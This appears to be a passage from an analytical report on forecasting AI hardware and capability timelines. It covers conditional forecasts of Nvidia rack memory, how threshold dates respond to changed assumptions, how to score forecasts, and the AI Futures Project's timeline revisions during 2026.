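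The overview in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives the conditions and the result for each of its scenarios, but no probabilities. In the mildest, oil and gas prices follow the path that futures markets imply and inflation peaks a little above 3.5%. In the most severe, energy prices stay high for a long time and inflation peaks above 6%. A reader can't tell from the overview how likely inflation above 6% was.

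CBO and the Bank of England have reasons for not saying how likely their conditions are, but those reasons don't apply to hardware forecasters. To give probabilities, CBO would have to predict the votes of the Congress it serves. People at the Bank told Bernanke that forecasting tax or spending measures before the government announced them could look like front-running its decisions. An independent forecaster has no duty to stay neutral about when Nvidia's Kyber rack will ship, and can say how likely each condition is.

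### What a hardware forecast should state

A forecast should specify the unit, the maker and the counting rule for its quantity. "Memory per scale-up system" could refer to an Nvidia rack or a Google pod, and a pod of 256 Ironwood TPUs already has about 50 TB. A forecast that "AI systems will reach 40 TB by 2028" would therefore already be true.

The forecaster should also list the chips in the series and, like CBO, give a cut-off date for the information, because chipmakers sometimes revise their specifications, as Nvidia did with Rubin's bandwidth.

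A forecast should next state its assumptions about products, supply and spending. A condition about the product itself is better than one about a single possible cause of a change. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, attributed the smaller test versions to the HBM shortage, while Wang linked the reported use of eight-layer stacks to rising memory costs. The condition "the HBM shortage ends" would not cover a case where supply is sufficient but taller stacks cost too much. "Rubin Ultra ships with at least 500 GB" covers both the shortage and the cost. The forecast still needs assumptions about supply and spending, because they affect how many systems customers receive, and about the build-out lag, the time from first shipments to wide use.

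Finally, the forecaster should give the probability that the conditions hold and name an observation that would void the forecast. That observation has to be public, dated and separate from the outcome. "Nvidia has not started volume shipments of Kyber by 31 December 2027" is much better than "memory growth slows", which would excuse every forecast that turned out too high. A public demonstration of Kyber would not be enough to show that the condition holds, because Jensen Huang demonstrated it onstage three months before SemiAnalysis reported the delay, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026).

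### A worked forecast for the end of 2028

The following original example combines all of these items. Its probabilities are illustrative judgements, not model output. The 40 TB threshold is about twice what a Rubin rack holds.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | HBM, in TB, in the largest Nvidia scale-up system in wide use on 31 December 2028 |
| Meaning of "wide use" | Customers have received at least 500,000 packages in systems of that size, by SemiAnalysis's estimate if Nvidia gives no figure |
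| Series | The first rack of each generation: Blackwell (13.8 TB) and Rubin (20.7 TB) |
| Information cut-off | 5 December 2026 |
| Product and date | Kyber racks with 144 packages start volume shipments by 31 December 2027, and the first Rubin Ultra to ship has at least 500 GB per package |
| Supply and spending | HBM shipments and the largest cloud companies' capital spending are both higher in 2028 than in 2027 |
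| Build-out lag | One year from first volume shipments to wide use |
| Probability that all conditions hold | 5% |
| Conditional forecast | If they all hold, an 80% chance of at least 40 TB |
| Void if | Kyber misses its date, Rubin Ultra has less than 500 GB, or HBM shipments or capital spending fail to rise |
| Unconditional forecast | A 19% chance of at least 40 TB |

Because the series has only two points, the forecast depends on what happens to the next product. The branches below cover every combination of conditions.

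To reach 40 TB, a Kyber rack needs at least 278 GB per package and an Oberon rack needs at least 556 GB. A Kyber rack with either of the two smaller versions that Tom's Hardware described would fall short, with 27.6 TB at 192 GB per package or 36.9 TB at 256 GB.

| Branch | Probability of branch | Chance of at least 40 TB | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber on time, at least 500 GB | 5% | 80% | 4% |
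| Kyber on time, less than 500 GB | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Kyber late, at least 500 GB | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Kyber late, less than 500 GB | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Supply or spending fails to rise | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |

The first four branches assume that supply and spending both rise. Multiplying each branch's probability by its chance of success and adding the results gives the unconditional forecast:

0.04 + 0.04 + 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.0075 ≈ 0.19.

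In the first branch, the rack would have at least 72 TB. The forecast still has a 20% chance of failure because delivering 500,000 packages of a new design to customers might take more than a year. In the fourth branch, an Oberon rack would have less than 36 TB, so the 5% allows for a Kyber rack that ships in early 2028 and spreads unusually fast, or for several linked racks.

These probabilities give most weight to the Kyber delay that James described, but leave some chance of an on-time launch because of Nvidia's denial.

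The conditions are also related, because a company that keeps to one part of its original plan is more likely to keep to the rest. The first branch therefore has a probability of 5%, instead of the about 3% it would have if Kyber's timing and package size were independent.

Branches make a forecast easier to update and let the forecaster publish in advance how each announcement would change it. If Nvidia confirms that Rubin Ultra has at least 500 GB, the second and fourth branches no longer apply. With the chance of a supply or spending problem left at 15%, the probability of reaching 40 TB rises from 19% to 63%. If Nvidia confirms a smaller package, the probability falls to 9%.

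### Objections to stating conditions

Conditions can let a forecaster escape being wrong if the forecaster publishes only conditional forecasts, chooses vague conditions or adds new ones after the event. Publishing an unconditional probability as well removes most of that freedom. *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* (Faust and Leeper, 2005) ranks unconditional forecasts above conditional ones as a way for central banks to be transparent. The probability of each condition is also a forecast, so if Kyber shipped late, that would count against someone who had given it an 80% chance of shipping on time.

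Forecasters can also check their record even when they say they aren't making predictions. EIA describes its projections as what "could happen given specific assumptions", but its *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026) still compares old projections with what happened.

The more conditions a forecast depends on, the less likely they are to all hold. Six independent conditions with an 80% chance each will all hold only 26% of the time. Forecasters should still state the conditions when the list is long, because a forecast of 110 TB per Nvidia rack in 2028 depends on Kyber whether or not they mention it, and readers should know if the combination is unlikely.

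A long list of conditions becomes hard to use because each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible combinations. Six conditions give 64. Forecasters should reserve separate branches for conditions that would change the answer a lot, and let the probabilities within each branch cover smaller uncertainties. This is why the build-out lag has no branch of its own in the example above.

The hardest objection to answer is that readers will remember only the number or the date. Bernanke warned that a forecast that missed because of its assumptions would hurt the Bank's reputation, even if the Bank had stated them. Similarly, an opinion article on RealClearMarkets (2026) included CBO's 6% underestimate of federal revenue in 2025 among its evidence that CBO's forecasts are "almost always wrong". Customs duties accounted for more than a third of that error, and CBO's projections assume by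 design that tariffs won't change.

A new name like EIA's Counterfactual Baseline may help a little, but it is better to lead with the unconditional forecast and put the probability in the same sentence as the number. If someone drops the conditions from "a 72 TB rack in 2028, if Kyber ships on time with 500 GB packages", the result is "a 72 TB rack in 2028", which the forecaster may think very unlikely. "A 19% chance of at least 40 TB by the end of 2028" is harder to shorten into something misleading.

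### Scoring a forecast whose condition failed

If Kyber doesn't start shipping until mid-2028, the conditional forecast (an 80% chance of at least 40 TB if all the conditions hold) is void. It counts as neither right nor wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Kyber had been on time.

The probability of the condition can still be scored, and so can the unconditional forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Kyber is late, a forecaster who gave it an 18% chance of being on time, roughly what the branches imply, would score 0.18², or about 0.03. One who trusted the roadmap and gave it 80% would score 0.64. If the largest system in wide use then has less than 40 TB, the unconditional forecast of 19% would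 score about 0.04.

A forecaster should not claim credit for a conditional forecast if its condition failed, even if the number was right. For example, a Kyber rack with 288 GB packages and an Oberon rack with 576 GB packages would both have 41.5 TB of memory. Someone who predicted 41.5 TB because they expected Kyber would have been lucky if Nvidia shipped the Oberon version. *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* makes the same point about central banks. Researchers usually score these banks' forecasts as if they were unconditional, but good predictions from a false assumption about policy could be a sign of a flawed process.

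A forecaster can learn from a miss by rerunning the old forecast with the conditions that actually occurred, as Bernanke recommends. Suppose someone predicted that a Rubin Ultra rack would have 110.6 TB, from 144 packages of 768 GB, on the sole stated condition that Kyber would be on time. Nvidia instead ships 72 packages of 256 GB, or 18.4 TB, so the forecast was six times too high. Rerunning it with a 72-package Oberon rack gives 55.3 TB, so the failed condition explains a factor of two. The remaining factor of three counts as the forecaster's error, because memory per package was not one of the conditions.

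The Bank of England has applied this method to its largest recent miss. British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates that later rises in energy prices account for about half of the error, and other global factors for most of the rest. A breakdown in Taylor's *Central reservations* groups surprises in energy prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and fiscal policy as the share due to conditioning assumptions. But the energy and other global shocks don't fully explain why inflation then stayed high for so long, which gave the Bank a reason to re-examine how it models wages and prices.

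CBO uses a simpler method and leaves out the item that the failed condition affected. In its review of the 2025 budget, CBO (2026) found that its January 2025 revenue projection was $203 billion too low, but only $89 billion too low when customs duties were excluded. The deficit was $101 billion smaller than projected with customs duties and $13 billion larger without them, so the failed condition reversed the direction of the error. CBO calls this method simplified because tariffs also affect income taxes and other revenue.

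The forecaster should decide before the result is known which failed conditions will excuse an error. CBO adjusts its projections for laws that Congress passes later, but in its main measure of accuracy it counts the effects of the new tariffs as error, because the effects of administrative changes can be hard to separate from everything else. Either rule is defensible, but a forecaster who chose afterwards could pick whichever made the forecast look better.

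A forecaster's record should also list the void forecasts. If 18 of 20 conditional forecasts were void, the other two are too few to show whether the forecaster has any skill, and the conditions were probably poorly chosen.

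## How far dates move when an assumption changes

The worked forecast of a 40 TB system estimated how likely such a system was by a fixed date. Many AI forecasts instead fix a level and estimate the threshold date, when some quantity will reach that level. Changing an assumption can move the threshold date by days or by years, depending on the assumption.

### The threshold date

If a quantity grows at a steady yearly rate *r*, its continuous growth rate is *g* = ln(1 + *r*), and after *n* years it has grown by a factor of e^(*gn*). Setting that factor equal to target ÷ current level and taking logarithms gives the wait, *n*. A forecast about wide use also has to add the build-out lag:

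threshold date = start date + ln(target ÷ current level) ÷ *g* + build-out lag.

Take a package with 100 TB per second of memory bandwidth. Rubin has 19.2 in 2026, and at 52% growth a year *g* is 0.419, so the launch date is

2026 + 1.650 ÷ 0.419 = 2029.9.

With a build-out lag of one year, wide use follows at 2030.9. These and the other bandwidth dates below are this report's own calculations. They treat launch years as whole numbers, so 2029.9 means 3.9 years after Rubin's launch.

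A later start date or a longer lag delays the threshold date by the same amount. Multiplying the current level by some ratio moves the date by ln(ratio) ÷ *g*, however distant the target is. Nvidia's cut from 22 to 19.2 TB per second therefore delays every threshold date by 0.136 ÷ 0.419 = 0.3 years, or about four months. A change in the growth rate scales the whole wait, so it moves distant dates the most.

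| Target (TB/s) | Launch date at 52% growth | Launch date at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2027.1 | 2027.7 |
| 100 | 2029.9 | 2032.3 |
| 1,000 | 2035.4 | 2041.1 |

The 30% rate roughly matches the longer record of Nvidia flagships. Using it makes the wait for every target 60% longer, which adds about seven months for the nearest and more than five and a half years for the most distant.

Forecasts of AI abilities follow the same arithmetic. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives an example based on OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings longer, so at one doubling every 218 days, AI would reach it 4.8 years after o1's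 release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be one doubling, or seven months, later. If the doubling time were four months, the date would be more than two years earlier.

### A package with 100 TB per second

The earlier lines fitted to the A100, H100, B200 and Rubin give a different date for each of Nvidia's figures for Rubin.

| Rubin's bandwidth (TB/s) | Launch date for 100 TB/s | 95% interval |
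|---|---|---|
| 13 (March 2025) | 2031.4 | 2028.8–2036.1 |
| 22 (January 2026) | 2029.6 | 2028.2–2031.4 |
| 19.2 (current) | 2030.0 | 2029.2–2030.9 |

Lowering the Rubin figure from 22 to 19.2 now delays the date by 0.4 years instead of 0.3. Rubin is the newest point, so lowering it also makes the line less steep. About half of the delay comes from a lower line in 2026 and half from slower growth after that.

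The interval for the date starts when the top of the prediction interval for bandwidth reaches 100 TB per second and ends when the bottom does. With Rubin at 13 TB per second, it runs from 2.6 years before the central date to 4.7 years after it. The late side is longer because the prediction interval keeps widening, so its bottom edge rises slowly.

These intervals are too narrow, as are the bandwidth intervals they are based on. The wider random walk, which uses the volatility of transistor costs, gives a central date of 2029.9 and an interval from 2028.1 to 2035.5. The interval extends about two years before the central date and five and a half years after it.

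Sometimes the range of forecast dates has no upper limit. When the trend is fitted to only the 80 GB A100, the H100 and the B200, the 95% interval for growth includes negative rates, so the lower bound of the prediction interval falls over time and never reaches 100.

The date can also jump because new flagship chips come out years apart. The current fit puts the 2030 flagship at 101 TB per second, 1% above the threshold of 100. If that chip had 99 instead, and Nvidia kept to two years between new flagships, the date would move to 2032. A probability for each flagship is therefore more informative than a single date. Under the random walk with transistor volatility, the chance of having at least 100 TB per second is 2% for the 2028 flagship, 52% for 2030, 85% for 2032 and 95% for 2034.

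Those probabilities are still based on average growth of 52% a year, which is probably too fast, so a date after 2030 is more likely than not.

### When the target is a limit

Sometimes the target is itself an estimate. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run could get before moving data took longer than the arithmetic. To finish a larger run in the same time, developers have to use more chips, and each chip then handles a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations but only about 3*d*² reads and writes, so smaller pieces need more data movement per operation. On an H100, the arithmetic and the data movement take equal time at about 900 rows. With smaller matrices, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory.

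Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of this work, put the limit for efficient three-month training runs at 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The H100 had a lower limit than the older A100 because its bandwidth had increased less than its arithmetic speed.

Further out is the "latency wall", which no number of extra chips can overcome. Training updates the model's weights after each batch of text. If a model has *N* parameters and trains on 20*N* tokens in batches of *B* tokens, it needs 20*N*/*B* updates, one after another. Each update passes forward and backward through every layer, with two multiplications per layer in each direction, and every multiplication has a minimum delay. All of this has to fit into the training time, so

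*N* ≤ (training time × *B*) ÷ (80 × number of layers × delay).

Epoch AI assumed three months, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. With these values, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Training compute rises with the square of *N* here, so halving the delay would raise the wall fourfold. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, it would reach the higher wall only about one year later. They warned that their estimates could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, which would move the date by 1.6 to 3.2 years at the same growth rate.

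The paper and Epoch AI's summary both put the efficiency limit about three years away. The paper's numbers support this. Its limit of 10²⁸ operations was 100 times the largest run to date, and at growth of 4.2 times a year, reaching it takes ln(100) ÷ ln(4.2) = 3.2 years. But the summary used a limit of 2 × 10²⁸, which is 400 times its figure of 5 × 10²⁵ for the largest known model. At growth of four to five times a year, that takes 3.7 to 4.3 years.

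The assumption about batch size mattered more than any of this. Larger batches mean fewer updates and more work to split between chips, but beyond some size they stop helping the model learn. Epoch AI had assumed that the useful batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. A few days before it published, Zhang and colleagues reported that the batch size grows faster, as 17.75 × (training tokens)^0.47. For a run at the original limit, that rule allows batches of more than 100 million tokens. With the same chips, the rule raises the point where efficiency starts to fall to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, 150 times the original limit, and makes the date 3.1 to 3.6 years later.

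The efficiency limit also rises with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run would have a limit nine times that of a three-month run, or about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations. This helps reconcile the limit with another 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. For that estimate, Epoch considered runs of two to nine months and found that 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch expected electricity to run short first, followed by chip manufacturing.

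Two years later, training runs still seem far below the limit. If the largest model of 2026 used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, in line with Nesov's latest guess for Claude Fable 5.0, compute would have to grow 67-fold to reach the limit of 2 × 10²⁸. That would take 2.6 to 3.0 years at the old growth rates, so the limit is about as far away as Epoch AI said it was in 2024. If the model instead used 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, Nesov's earlier estimate, it would take 1.7 to 2.0 years.

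The limit has probably risen since the 2024 calculation, which assumed eight-GPU servers with slower links between them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that much faster links between servers could raise it about 100-fold, and Nvidia's standard rack now joins 72 packages with NVLink. Estimating how far that raises the limit would take a new calculation, so 2 × 10²⁸ is not a reliable limit for today's hardware.

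### When growth slows partway

A trend may also continue for a few years and then slow. If growth falls from *g*₁ to *g*₂ on some date, the delay to a later threshold is

(original threshold date − date of slowdown) × (*g*₁ ÷ *g*₂ − 1).

If *g* for bandwidth halved in 2028, cutting annual growth from 52% to 23%, the projected date for a 100 TB per second package would slip by two years, from 2029.9 to 2031.9. The date for a 1,000 TB per second package would slip by more than seven years, from 2035.4 to 2042.9.

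Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply this reasoning to AI abilities. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the training methods, and better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the improvement of methods. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons.

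One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone was already further away and more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

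The model has some experimental support. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in size, a single slope relating the logarithms of compute and time horizon accounts for about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. But this evidence comes from only two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for this levelling off, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

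Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute is the only input to better methods is more doubtful, because it rules out AI speeding up its own development by doing the work of researchers. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If compute growth halved and hiring continued, time horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter much more, because their number can grow far faster than a company's staff. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until this feedback loop begins, and by late 2026 some forecasters thought it had begun.

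### A year of revised AI forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times since December 2025. It publishes most of the inputs it changes, so these revisions show how much forecasts of AI progress depend on hardware.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

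The next changes went the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, cut the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, but their dates barely changed.

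The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

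| Update | Main inputs changed | Effect on dates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Smaller speed-up from AI research assistance | Full coding automation 3–5 years later |
| April 2026 | Faster doubling of time horizons; lower requirement (Kokotajlo only) | Automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Two new forecasting methods | Slightly sooner |
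| November 2026 | 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all authors); Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029 |

A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. That is a different milestone from an automated coder, so the changes in the table shouldn't be added together.

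The forecast date also depended on the choice of method in November. Extrapolating AI's recent gains in research judgement gave July or September 2027, while extrapolating the speed-up that AI company staff reported gave mid-2028. The full model, using only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. METR's own estimate was also imprecise, as it would not have been surprised by overall progress at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A milestone two years away at the historical rate would take 18 months at 1.3 times that rate and eight months at 3 times.

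None of these revisions visibly depended on chip specifications. Halstead noted in August that the model's input data had not been updated since December, although his expectations for AI companies' capital spending had risen. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute to slow, but their main adjustment was to stretch the *AI 2027* timeline to match the slower pace of actual progress. This moved its period of explosive AI progress from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

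Hardware may have had an indirect effect in November. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR did not think faster growth in training compute explained much of the acceleration, but argues that compute for experiments probably did contribute. If so, part of the speed-up fits Whitfill and colleagues' model and could fade when compute growth slows. Even then, the effect would depend on the total computing power a company has for research. A forecaster who learned that Rubin Ultra would have 192 GB per package instead of 1 TB would have little reason to change any date in the table, unless the smaller memory also changed how much research AI companies could do.

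### Why a six-week delay can cost two days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The threshold formula seems to imply that whatever the model leads to will also come six weeks late.

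The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep improving training methods during the delay, so the run should start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. A delay postpones a date by its full length only when everything the date depends on has to wait.

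Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, the estimated delays are about two months for the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months for the second. Because the waits recur with every model and slow the feedback from one model to the next, they act more like a cut in the growth rate and so delay the later milestone more.

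The exact figures deserve caution because they come from a model whose predictions had just missed the speed-up METR reported. The mechanism is more reliable and also applies to hardware. If Nvidia's Kyber rack arrives a year late, so will AI models that only Kyber could serve, but a developer with access to a large enough Google pod may lose no time.

### Publishing a revision

The AI Futures Project's April update lists the reasons its forecasts changed, but not how much each one moved the dates. The threshold formula gives a rough breakdown for Kokotajlo's forecast. At the end of 2025, his date for an automated coder was about 3.9 years away. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens that wait by 27%, or 1.1 years. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which take six months at the new rate. Together, the two changes bring the date forward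 by about 1.6 years, close to the change he reported, and the faster doubling time accounts for about two-thirds of that. The split is approximate because the group's model doesn't assume steady exponential growth.

For a simple forecast, the change in date can also be calculated exactly. Suppose a forecaster predicts when packages with 100 TB per second of bandwidth will be in wide use, then revises three inputs. The new growth rate and lag are illustrative.

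| Input | Reason for change | Old | New | Effect on date (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's bandwidth | Nvidia's correction | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | +0.36 |
| Growth per year | Forecaster's judgement | 55% | 40% | +1.09 |
| Build-out lag | Evidence of slower deliveries | 1 year | 1.5 years | +0.50 |
| **Date of wide use** | | **2030.45** | **2032.40** | **+1.95** |

Such a table is usually made by changing one input at a time and recording how far the date moves at each step. The order of the changes affects the result. If bandwidth is changed first, it accounts for 0.31 years and growth for 1.14, while if growth is changed first, bandwidth accounts for 0.40 years and growth for 1.05. The table uses the average for each input. The lag is added at the end, so its effect is the same in any order.

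The table should include the reasons so that readers can see what could reverse the change. Nvidia's correction is a fact about a chip that has already shipped, but the lower growth rate is a judgement. It accounts for more than half of the revision, so readers who disagree with it can reverse most of the change.

The forecaster should also distinguish a revised date from the passage of time. If a 2024 forecast puts a limit three years away and a 2026 forecast still puts it three years away, the predicted date has moved from 2027 to 2029.

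Adding a nearer threshold lets readers test the revision sooner. For packages with 50 TB per second, the old inputs give a date of 2028.9 for wide use, and the new ones give 2030.3. If such packages are common by early 2029, the forecaster will know that the new inputs were too pessimistic, well before either of the dates forecast for 100 TB per second.
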